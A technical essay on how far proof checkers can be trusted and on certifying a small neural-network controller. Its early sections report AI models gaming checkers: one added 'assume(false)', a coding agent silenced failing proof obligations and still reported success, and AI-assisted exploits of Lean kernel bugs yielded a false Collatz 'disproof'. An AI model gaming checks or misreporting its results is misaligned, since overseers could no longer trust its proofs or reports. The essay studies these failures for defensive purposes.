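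These numbers are only roughly comparable. A line of OCaml often does more than a line of C++. Most counts leave out libraries such as GMP, where exact arithmetic may take thousands of lines. The Carcara figure includes untrusted code, while the KeYmaera X figure omits the trusted solvers Mathematica and Z3. The boundary of the core may also be unclear. A Rocq developer explains in the forum thread that the kernel and the separate checker have merged, so the trusted code is now spread over parts of three folders. The cores also differ in what they can check. Lean's kernel can check a proof of the RASM theorem, while Carcara can check only refutations that use its fixed list of rules.

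### Why a small core should help

According to lecture slides from the ITP School (2023), a prover is much more reliable when its correctness depends on only a small amount of code. One reason is that people can read that code. pqnelson's *On Kernel Size* quotes a 1997 article in which Barendregt asked for a checker that one can verify "by hand". A logician might check 500 lines this way in a few days, but a regulator is unlikely to try to check 20,000.

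A small core is also easier to reimplement. Metamath has 17 verifiers because each takes little work to write. Lean 3 had several external checkers, but they stopped working when the developers redesigned the system for Lean 4. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents the first complete replacement. Carneiro considers testing a poor way to find soundness errors, because they are rare and usually occur in cases the developer never thought of.

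The third reason to keep a checker small is that a longer checker needs a longer proof of correctness. Researchers have verified an implementation of the HOL Light kernel, but nobody has finished doing the same for Lean's kernel.

This matters more when the prover can't be trusted. An honest prover exploits a checker's error only by accident, but a program rewarded for accepted proofs benefits from any error it can find, and some AI models now learn to write proofs this way. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) argues that such training is likely to produce models that cheat, as reinforcement learning has often done elsewhere. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, cites two simpler cases of cheating. One model learned to add `assume(false)` to its programs, which makes everything after it provable. A coding agent used an assumption to silence failing proof obligations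 and still reported success. A checker can easily forbid such commands, but a model under the same pressure would then gain from errors in the checker itself.

### Where the errors were

The histories of Lean and Rocq support the case for simplicity. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. For Lean 4, the developers rewrote almost everything except the kernel, which they extended, mostly for speed, with arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and a built-in way to read the fields of a record. These extensions introduced several soundness bugs. For Rocq, the forum thread cites about one critical bug a year, and a developer in the thread calls the module system "fuzzy" and another feature "outright broken".

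Two Rocq bugs published in 2026 fit this pattern. The first involves the universe check, which stops a type from containing itself. A user can switch the check off inside a module, and Rocq should switch it back on when the module ends. According to OSV's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close*, one copy of the setting stayed off. Rocq then reported that the check was on while the kernel accepted definitions that lead to a contradiction. The resulting proof of "false" uses no axioms, so listing its axioms would not reveal the problem. The second bug, described in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026), is in the guard condition, which rejects recursive functions that might never finish. For some groups of functions that call one another, Rocq treated a parameter as unchanged without checking every call.

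For Agda, whose core has no clear boundary, it is hard even to say whether a given bug is in the core.

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had failed to reject certain definitions containing a variable that nothing had introduced. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) plays down the danger on the grounds that an attacker had to run a program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already make Lean accept a bad proof by more direct means. The bug did not affect the comparator, which rechecks proofs separately.

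Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The bug it exploited did affect the comparator. It was in how the kernel handles nested inductive types, such as a tree that holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a type into simpler ones. If none of the type's fields used a parameter, the conversion dropped it before the kernel had checked it, so an attacker could hide an invalid expression there. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) locates the missing check in the kernel's file for inductive types. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the mistake, but a program can bypass it by sending a definition directly to the kernel.

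The discovery prompted a wider review. The notes for the next major release, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list five soundness fixes and a possible sixth, including fixes for the two bugs above. Two of these bugs could fool a user who relied on the comparator alone. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated another false proof, which exploited a library function that cuts up strings. The company found the flaw while experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review, and stresses that the flaw was not in the kernel.

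Checkers for solver proofs have a mixed record too. Philipp found soundness defects in three of them, including drat-trim, a widely used checker for DRAT proofs. He also found defects in five solvers. Four of these, including Z3, returned UNSAT for problems that have a solution.

Most of the bugs in Rocq and Lean were in conveniences and optimisations rather than in elementary rules such as the step from "A and B" to "A". This suggests that a simple logic protects users more than a low line count does. But elementary operations can also go wrong, and Adams notes that most HOL systems, perhaps all, have had trouble with substitution at some stage. He also claims that he can prove "false" in HOL Light with about five lines of code and leave no trace. John Harrison had proved the HOL Light kernel consistent, but his proof doesn't cover the surrounding programming language, which lets a user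 tamper with the kernel's data, and even a 500-line core gives little protection if untrusted code can do that.

The number of reported bugs also depends on how hard people look. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that the bugs surfaced together in July because AI models had become strong enough to find them. A prover with no reported bugs may just have had fewer people or programs looking for them.

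### What smallness costs

A simple checker needs more detail in the proof, and somebody has to supply it. SAT solvers provide the clearest measurements. Consider four clauses that cannot all be true:

$$(1)\ x \vee y \qquad (2)\ x \vee \neg y \qquad (3)\ \neg x \vee y \qquad (4)\ \neg x \vee \neg y$$

A DRAT proof lists only the new clauses, which here are "x" and then the empty clause. To check the first, a program assumes that x is false and searches all the clauses for consequences until it finds a contradiction. An LRAT proof adds the hint "1, 2". With x false, clause 1 makes y true, which violates clause 2. For the empty clause, the hint is "5, 3, 4", where 5 is the clause just proved. The checker looks up these three clauses without searching.

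Baek, Carneiro and Heule (2021) report in *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* that checking a DRAT proof typically takes about twice as long as solving the problem, while checking an LRAT proof takes negligible time. The solver has the hints that LRAT requires when it derives a clause, but recording them is complicated for some kinds of inference. The designers of DRAT left the hints out because requiring a full explanation of every step had proved impractical for solver developers.

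The choice of rules also affects proof length. For some families of formulas, proofs that use only resolution become infeasibly large. DRAT avoids some of this growth by allowing a proof to add a clause that does not follow from the others, as long as the clause does not make a solvable problem unsolvable. The checker for this rule is longer than one for resolution, and its correctness is less obvious.

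Developers may abandon a useful method when it doesn't fit the proof format. Some SAT solvers can use Gaussian elimination on constraints of the form "exactly one of a and b is true". Writing the result as a DRAT proof is difficult and can use up all the time the method saves, so competitors switch it off and accept a weaker solver in exchange for checkable answers.

A small trusted core can also make checking slower, though how much slower depends heavily on how the developers build the checker. Lean4Lean takes 20% to 50% longer than Lean's C++ kernel, which is reasonable for a program that can recheck all of mathlib. The Imandra checker by Desmartin and colleagues took about 2,000 times as long as its C++ predecessor. But Philipp's verified LRAT checker is as fast as the fastest unverified one on a single processor thread, and faster on eight. It can check many steps at once because the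 agents that built it also proved that checking each step separately is enough. If a step is unusual, the checker switches to a slower method that works through the proof in order.

### Proving the checker correct

A checker doesn't have to be short if someone has proved that it accepts only true claims. The user then has to trust the theorem about the checker, the system that checked that theorem and the compiler, instead of the checker's code. With the verified compiler CakeML, the proof can extend down to machine code.

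The verified version of the HOL Light kernel follows this route. Its developers defined what HOL statements mean in set theory, proved that the inference rules respect this meaning, and proved that the program follows the rules. They checked all of this in another prover, HOL4. A consistent prover as strong as these cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so such a project has to assume something stronger than the logic it verifies. Similarly, an earlier proof of Lean's consistency assumes standard set theory plus axioms about very large infinite sets.

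Lean4Lean shows how much work such a proof takes. Carneiro wrote down Lean's typing rules and began to prove that his checker follows them. While doing so, he found an error in his earlier proof that every Lean expression has essentially one type. He still believes the statement but now lists it as a conjecture. Lean's consistency can be proved without this conjecture, but the checker's correctness depends on it. Nested inductive types, the source of the Collatz bug, are among the last parts still to be formalised. Lean4Lean had the same bug because Carneiro had copied this part of its design from the official kernel.

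Philipp uses AI agents to write verified proof checkers. The agents first write a specification and a checker in Isabelle, with a proof that the checker is sound. They then write a faster checker in Rust and verify it with Verus, a tool that sends its proof obligations to Z3. Because Z3 has had soundness bugs, the agents also built checkers for Z3's answers. These certified the answers to all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages, which include the checkers themselves. The user still has to trust Isabelle's kernel, the compilers, several parsers and the front end of Verus. A human reviews the specifications, but nobody reads the generated code or proofs.

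In an early version of this project's checker, the proof did not cover the choice between the commands that report success and failure. Someone could swap the two commands, and Verus would still verify the program. The altered program printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. Philipp's agents extended the proof to cover the choice of command, but the few lines that print the answer are still trusted.

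### Running a verified program inside the prover

Reflection shortens proofs by replacing many small steps with one computation. Suppose a user writes a Lean function `check` that tests Farkas coefficients against a list of constraints. In outline, the user then proves this theorem once:

```
theorem check_sound (cs : List Constraint) (ys : List Rat) :
    check cs ys = true → ¬ ∃ z, Satisfies z cs
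```

In the active case of the one-neuron query, `cs` contains the four constraints and `ys` contains 1, 2, 2 and −1. Lean then only has to show that `check` returns "true", which it can do by running it. The same theorem applies to every other Farkas argument, however many a network needs.

Lean's kernel can evaluate the function step by step, which gives the user nothing new to trust but may be too slow for large computations. Lean can also compile the function to machine code and accept the answer, which is much faster but adds the compiler to the trusted core. Lean records the use of the compiler as an extra axiom, so a reader can see which theorems depend on it.

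*count-catcher* (2026) uses compiled code to prove how many solutions a formula has, and lists what the user must therefore also trust: the Lean compiler, the runtime (the supporting code for compiled programs), the GMP library, and some fast replacements for library functions that nobody has proved equivalent to the originals. To compensate, the developers tested their checker on more than twelve million generated and deliberately damaged certificates, and it accepted only those with a correct count.

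The risk from the runtime is real. *Who watches the watchers*, by kirancodes, reports that a file-reading function in Lean's runtime could write past the end of its memory in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the error. Rocq's fast evaluators pose a similar risk. *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct* mentions an old exploit that used one of them, together with a very large data type, to prove "false" without any axioms.

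### Adding the detail afterwards

The main drawback of a small trusted core is time, which solvers can reduce by recording the details that are easy to record. Baek and colleagues designed the FRAT format for this. A solver can attach hints to proof steps or omit them, and the elaborator fills in the missing hints and writes an LRAT proof. Compared with a similar DRAT toolchain, this cut median elaboration time by more than 84% and median peak memory by more than 94%.

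The same idea might help with Lean's most troublesome feature. An experimental project by Breitner translates inductive types into simpler definitions, so a verified checker for a smaller logic could check the translated proofs without any code for nested types. The user would have to be sure that the translated theorem means the same as the original, and so would rely less on the kernel and more on that comparison.

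### Using several checkers

The remaining option is to accept that each checker may have errors and run more than one. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the faulty proofs that an honest prover produces, and their errors are independent. Both checkers will then accept only one in 100 million of those proofs. This calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who knows a bug in each checker, because the attacker can write a single proof that exploits both bugs.

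Kumar's Collatz proof passed both Lean's kernel and an older version of the independent checker nanoda, according to the Lean developers' account, which forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's kernel skipped one expression in the proof. Nanoda examined that expression, but the older version accepted it because of an unrelated bug in how it read fields from records. The nanoda developer had fixed this bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

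A second checker still helped, because the attack needed two separate bugs and failed against the current version of nanoda, but users have to keep both programs up to date. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advises anyone who may receive malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well, and promises investment in more independent checkers.

Independent checkers are hard to write, because even separate programs can share a bug. Lean4Lean is a separate program in a different language, but it had the same bug as the kernel it was modelled on. In Philipp's project, separate agents write the two checkers for most formats, but the agents writing the second checker read the specification of the first, and one parser follows the other. Running both checkers doesn't help if they misread an input in the same way.

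### If the statement is the likelier error

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, said he had never seen work spoilt by a soundness bug in a prover, but had seen many projects spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. On this view, reducing a kernel from 20,000 lines to 500 is a poor use of effort when the definitions used in the proofs are probably wrong.

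Philipp's results give this view some support. One solver he examined produces valid proofs, but they refute a different problem from the one in its input file. Improving the checker's rules would not fix that. He also planted defects in his own system to see which would get through. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the surrounding tools, which are meant to stop agents from changing specifications or hiding gaps, failed in six places until he fixed them. An adversary who can't break the checker may be able to change the statement being proved instead. For this reason, Philipp freezes each specification after a review, but he admits that a wrong specification can be frozen too.

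Adams accepted that users have bigger worries than soundness bugs but thought Paulson's experience would not last. Most people who wrote formal proofs in 2012 were academics with no motive to cheat. Adams expected companies to outsource proofs to contractors, and some contractors to exploit soundness bugs under commercial pressure. AI systems that are rewarded for accepted proofs now have a comparable incentive, and the Collatz proof shows that such an exploit is possible. Checking the theorem's statement would not have exposed the exploit, because the fault was in the kernel.

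Paulson's observation is still the better guide when a team writes proofs about its own controller. Its members have nothing to gain from a kernel bug, and their time is better spent on the definitions. A regulator who accepts proofs from suppliers or AI systems is in the position Adams described and needs a checker that can withstand a deliberate attack. Such a checker also makes it safe for the regulator to read only the statement.

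Specialists disagree about how quickly people would detect a skilled attack. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet between two of them, Max and Thomas. Max expects that, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result will pass the comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone finds the flaw, which may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but he thinks experts would notice sooner. The comparator works from a plain data file that can't run code, so experts can examine a suspicious proof safely and from many angles. For example, when someone wrote out the invalid definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean source code, Lean rejected it before it reached the kernel.

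## Joining several formats into one argument about a controller

Even a perfect checker can only check claims that its format can express, and no format described so far can express everything in a claim about a controller. One such claim is that the one-neuron controller reaches $[0,2]$ safely with probability at least one half. This claim has four parts, including a model of the plant (the physical system under control).

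| Ingredient | In the one-neuron example | Suitable formats | Where they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem about probability | the RASM conditions imply the bound | Lean | impractical for large networks |
| Inequalities over a continuous region | $V$ falls on average at every state above 2 | Farkas coefficients, sums of squares | no rules for probability |
| Facts about the network | the neuron outputs $x$ when $x > 2$ | Marabou's trees, Alethe | one use of the network, not a whole run |
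| Model of the plant | $x' = x + u + w$, with a random shock | Lean, or dL for differential equations | dL has no probabilities |

An engineer therefore has to combine formats, and an error where two of them join can escape every individual checker.

### One language for every certificate

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme proposes a single language for arguments that combine several formats. It lists eight kinds of certificate that could be useful: barrier certificates, reach-avoid supermartingales, contraction metrics, Alethe certificates, LFSC proofs, branch-and-bound certificates such as VIPR files, certificates based on bound propagation or similar methods, and proofs by Noetherian induction. The language is meant to let an AI system searching for a proof use any valid argument it finds.

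The claims he has in mind typically have the form

$$\forall \theta \in \Theta,\quad \mathbb{P}\Big(B\big(x(t_1(\theta)),\theta\big) \,\Big|\, A\big(x(t_0(\theta)),\theta\big)\Big) \in [\,l(\theta), u(\theta)\,].$$

If the state $x$ satisfies $A$ at time $t_0$, then it satisfies $B$ at time $t_1$ with probability between $l$ and $u$. The parameter $\theta$ could be the starting state, for example.

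A RASM doesn't fit this form directly because its claim has no time limit, but one can convert it. The conversion adds a variable to the model that records whether the system reached the target or the unsafe set first. The proof of the RASM theorem bounds the average number of steps by $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$, which is at most 8 for the one-neuron controller. The probability of needing more than $t$ steps is therefore at most $8/t$, so the controller succeeds within 80 steps with probability at least $\frac12 - \frac1{10}$, or 40%. A unified language would need a rule for this conversion.

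Some specifications compare what happens under the controller with what would have happened if it had done nothing. In Dalrymple's example, the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would otherwise have been unharmed must be below $10^{-4}$. Suppose harm means entering the unsafe set. If the one-neuron controller did nothing, the first shock would take the state from $[3,4]$ to 8 or more, which is in the unsafe set. With the controller, the system fails only after two shocks in a row, so it would also have failed without the controller. The probability of such harm is therefore zero, even though the system with the controller fails about 1.1% of the time. Proving this requires a model that runs the system with and without the controller on the same shocks.

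In another edition of the thesis, Dalrymple adds a weaker kind of evidence because he is unsure whether AI systems will find enough proofs. It is a record of a randomised calculation whose method is proven to give the right answer approximately or in the long run. The checker confirms that the record is valid and that its random numbers come from a public source. Without the second check, a supplier could try many sets of random numbers and submit the one with the best result. For example, if each set were used for 100 simulated runs of the one-neuron controller, about one set in three would show no failures.

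### Cutting the state space into pieces

Grids and interval bounds work only on bounded regions, but a model may allow arbitrarily large states. In a footnote, Dalrymple sketches a solution that would use induction and case analysis to reduce the problem to finitely many proof obligations, each about a compact set (for ordinary coordinates, a closed and bounded one). A primitive certificate, such as a numerical bound, would then prove each one.

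The induction he names, Noetherian induction, proves a claim for every case by assuming it for all smaller cases. It is valid if no sequence of cases can keep getting smaller forever. Suppose the one-neuron system could start at any $x \ge 0$. Let band 0 be $[0,2]$ and band $n$ be $[2^n, 2^{n+1}]$ for $n \ge 1$. The claim is that from band $n$, the system reaches $[0,2]$ with probability at least $0.9^n$ without rising above its starting value.

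In band 0, the system is already in the target. From any higher band $n$, a step without a shock has probability 0.9 and halves the state, which moves the system to band $n-1$. By the induction hypothesis, the system then succeeds with probability at least $0.9^{n-1}$, so its probability of success from band $n$ is at least $0.9 \cdot 0.9^{n-1} = 0.9^n$.

It remains to show that the controller really moves the state down one band. This seems to require a separate proof for each of infinitely many bands. But the neuron has no added constant, so dividing the state by $2^n$ turns all these obligations into the same one:

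$$\tfrac12 \le y - \tfrac12\max(0,y) \le 1 \quad\text{for all } y \in [1,2].$$

This is a linear claim about a compact set, and Farkas coefficients can prove it. Most networks have bias terms and don't scale this way, so an engineer would need a different argument for large states. The footnote gives no general method for finding one.

A proof by cases also has to show that the cases leave no gaps. If one certificate covers $[2, 4.9]$ and another covers $[5, 8]$, both may be valid while the states between 4.9 and 5 have no proof. When two stages run in sequence and each succeeds with probability 90%, the overall probability is 81%, but only if the second stage may start from every state where the first can end. Participants in the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, listed as an open question how to construct a safety proof for a composite system from proofs about its components.

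### The programme since 2024

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the programme's machine learning side, including AI systems that produce certificates, but cancelled this part in late 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he expected many of these capabilities to arrive soon in ordinary frontier models. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as programme director, wrote the May 2026 thesis, which moves the £18 million to tooling.

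Ammann keeps most of the 2024 list of certificates, including LFSC, Alethe and reach-avoid supermartingales, but drops contraction metrics and Noetherian induction from her examples. She does not repeat the footnote's plan. She still wants a common foundation for many modelling languages, and gives more detail than the first thesis about how AI systems would work with proofs. They would store models, specifications and proofs in a shared database, which could reject changes submitted without a proof. Each AI agent would work on its own copy, and the system would merge the copies later.

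Ammann also wants checking to be fast and parallel, without a serial kernel as a bottleneck. Certificates for controllers suit this well, since different programs can check the leaves of a Marabou tree at the same time. The trusted core can still be small, because many copies of a small checker can run side by side. Ammann expects the checker to stay "small and trusted".

But the database then becomes part of what users have to trust. Suppose one agent changes the probability of a shock in the model from 0.1 to 0.3, while another stores a proof based on the old value. Each change is valid separately, but after the merge the proof no longer applies to the current model. The system has to detect this and require a new proof, and an error in the code that tracks such dependencies could cause the system to present a false claim as proved.

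The effort to unify the formalisms has also narrowed. The mathematician John Baez, who follows the programme from outside, reports in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that many teams had been designing formalisms for one researcher, David Jaz Myers, to integrate. All but a few have since left the main project, though they can continue their own work. The remaining teams planned a 300-page account of the whole system by September 2026. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, of which 15 are active and 7 are closed.

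Some software has appeared. Ink & Switch hosts a notebook for the programme that presents both a modelling language for systems such as truck fleets and alifib, an experimental proof assistant whose programs are diagrams. HASH, a company that leads the programme's work on how people and AI interact, has released a graph database and a query language, and is developing an editor for Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes that run in parallel. HASH considers its tools a close match for Ammann's requirements. None of these projects is presented as a checker for several kinds of certificate at once, and ARIA says the toolkit is still being built and tested. ARIA has dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead, so a certified physical controller is now a less immediate goal.

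### A certificate file for the one-neuron controller

Without a common language, an engineer can still collect the parts in one file. The layout below is only an illustration, and none of the tools described so far reads it:

```
model     state x in [0,10],  next state x + u + w
          w = 5 with probability 1/10, otherwise 0
          start [3,4], target [0,2], unsafe [8,10]
network   u = -1/2 * max(0, 1*x + 0)
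          fingerprint of controller.onnx
function  V(x) = x/4
claim     p = 1/2
decrease  epsilon = 1/8
theorem   RASM theorem, with library name and version
proofs    1.alethe  2.alethe  3.alethe  4.alethe  5.alethe
```

Each of the five proofs refutes the negation of one obligation:

| Obligation | Query that must be UNSAT | Refutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nonnegativity | $0 \le x \le 10$ and $x/4 < 0$ | multipliers 1 and 4 |
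| 2. Initial condition | $3 \le x \le 4$ and $x/4 > 1$ | multipliers 1 and 4 |
| 3. Safety | $8 \le x \le 10$ and $x/4 < 2$ | multipliers 1 and 4 |
| 4. Expected decrease | $2 < x \le 8$ and $x - e < \frac12$, where $e$ is the average next state | the seven-step Alethe proof |
| 5. Next state allowed | $2 < x < 8$ and $x'$ is outside $[0,10]$ | $x'$ is always between 1 and 9 |

The fifth obligation is easy to forget because it is not one of the four RASM conditions. The theorem assumes that the next state stays in the state space, since $V$ might be negative outside it. The obligation covers only states between 2 and 8 because what the system does after reaching the target or the unsafe set doesn't affect the argument.

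Existing programs can check some of this file, but not the joins:

| Part | What checks it | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| RASM theorem | Lean's kernel, once someone has proved the theorem in Lean | whether its assumptions match the five obligations |
| Five refutations | Carcara | whether each query expresses its obligation |
| $p$ and $\varepsilon$ | nothing | whether the queries use these values |
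| Average next state | nothing, unless Lean derives it from the model | whether $e$ is the correct average |
| Network | nothing | whether the queries describe the ONNX file and the car, pump or aircraft runs that file |
| Model | a human reader | whether the plant behaves like the model |

To see why the joins matter, suppose the supplier changes one line of the file to `p = 99/100`. The new claim is false, since the true probability is about 98.9%, but Carcara still accepts all five refutations and Lean still accepts the theorem. The error is in the third query, which uses a threshold of 2. That is correct for $p = \frac12$, but $p = 0.99$ requires 100.

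The remedy, which Necula used for proof-carrying code, is for the recipient's program to generate the queries itself from the model, the network, $V$, $p$ and $\varepsilon$. For $p = 0.99$, its third query is whether there is an unsafe state with $x/4 < 100$. Every unsafe state satisfies this inequality, so the query has no valid refutation and the supplier's proof does not match it.

This generator becomes part of the trusted core, but someone could write it in Lean and prove that the RASM conditions hold whenever all its queries are UNSAT. The Lean proof would then still depend on the queries being UNSAT. The user can assume this based on Carcara's result, as Vehicle's users assume Marabou's answers in Agda, or run a verified checker inside Lean. For one neuron, the user can avoid the problem by proving all five obligations directly in Lean, but that would hardly be practical for the query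 with 3,072 neurons described earlier.

### Whether the file concerns the deployed weights

If the supplier retrains the controller and its output weight changes from $-\frac12$ to $-0.2$, a single shock at $x = 4$ leads to $4 - 0.8 + 5 = 8.2$, which is unsafe. The old certificate is still a valid proof, but only about the old weights. Ammann raises this problem for regulators, who need a good reason to believe that a proof is about the system they are assessing.

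A cryptographic fingerprint can help show that the proof is about the network the device runs. It is a short number computed from a file in such a way that nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same number. When the recipient's program generates the queries, it has to compute the fingerprint and read the weights from the same file. If it took the weights from the supplier's summary instead, the fingerprint could belong to one network and the proof to another. The device must also compare the fingerprint with that of the network it loads every time it starts.

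Some suppliers will want to keep their weights secret. In principle, they could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a regulator that the certificate passes its check for weights with a given fingerprint, without revealing the weights. Ammann mentions this method along with confidential computing and supply-chain security, but thinks adapting them to verified controllers needs further work.

### Rounding in the deployed network

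Even with the right weights, the processor computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) took networks that a complete verifier had declared robust around certain images and found slightly altered versions of those images that changed the networks' answers. PICID's exact arithmetic makes the proof about the ideal network exact but does not change the deployed network, so the problem remains.

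One fix is to bound the rounding error and include it in the claim. When a processor adds up 256 products in single precision, in any order, the error is at most about 0.0015% of the sum of the products' absolute values. An engineer can add such bounds layer by layer and then prove the obligations for every action within the resulting distance of the ideal action. This adds only one variable to a linear query. If the one-neuron controller's action could be off by up to 0.01, for example, $V$ would still fall by at least 0.1225 on average, compared with 0.125 before, so the proof would work with a slightly smaller $\varepsilon$.

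This fix needs some margin, and the CERSYVE results suggested that certificate networks often lack it. The fix also assumes that the engineer knows the hardware's precision. If the supplier moves the network to a chip that uses 8-bit numbers, the bound no longer applies.

The other fix is to prove that the deployed program computes what the proof describes. Dalrymple included as a stretch goal software that compiles a network into a package with high assurance that it implements exactly the verified function. VeriPhy's proofs already extend to machine code for run-time monitors, but monitors are much smaller programs than most networks.

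### Whether the model is right

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, considers the model the weak point of the approach. He argues that a proof is about a description of the world, and that any such description is approximate. He also thinks the most worrying threats from AI involve systems too complex to model well enough. Better checkers would not help with either problem.

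The one-neuron example shows how much this can matter. If the true probability of a shock is $r$ instead of 0.1, the controller fails with probability

$$q = \frac{r^2}{1 - r + r^2}.$$

The claim of at least 50% success remains true until $r$ exceeds about 0.62. The finite certificate for the same controller gave a bound of 98%, but that claim becomes false once $r$ exceeds about 0.133. The tighter bound is more useful, but it depends much more on the model's accuracy.

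The programme's main reply is human audit. Dalrymple treats the mathematical models as the root of trust, so teams have to review the models and every later change, and the modelling language has to be readable. An auditor of the one-neuron model might ask where the value $r = 0.1$ comes from. If the engineers saw 5 shocks in 50 steps, a standard 95% confidence interval for $r$ runs from about 0.03 to 0.22. These data easily support the 50% claim but not the 98% claim.

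Both theses also call for models that can leave a quantity uncertain without giving it a single probability. The engineers could allow any $r$ up to 0.22 and claim 94% success. But shocks would still be independent in the model, and an auditor who knows that gusts tend to come in groups should object to that too.

Dalrymple also excludes from early applications any area where scientists lack a solid understanding, where measurement is the main difficulty, or where small differences in the starting conditions make predictions unreliable. Electricity grids may qualify, but with these criteria he seems to concede much of Dickson's point about the more complex threats.

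The second part of the reply is run-time monitoring, which Ammann also keeps. A monitor compares incoming data with the model, as in ModelPlex, and the 2024 plan includes a backup controller for when the system cannot verify that the main one is safe.

How well monitoring works depends on the error. The model allows only shocks of 0 or 5, so a monitor would detect a shock of 6 the first time it happened. But if it happened at $x = 4$, the next state would be 8, which is already unsafe. A wrong probability takes longer to detect. In 1,000 steps, the model predicts about 100 shocks, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. If $r$ were 0.133, there would be about 133 shocks, enough to trigger an alarm. A task takes 1.2 steps on average, so the controller would have completed hundreds of tasks by then.
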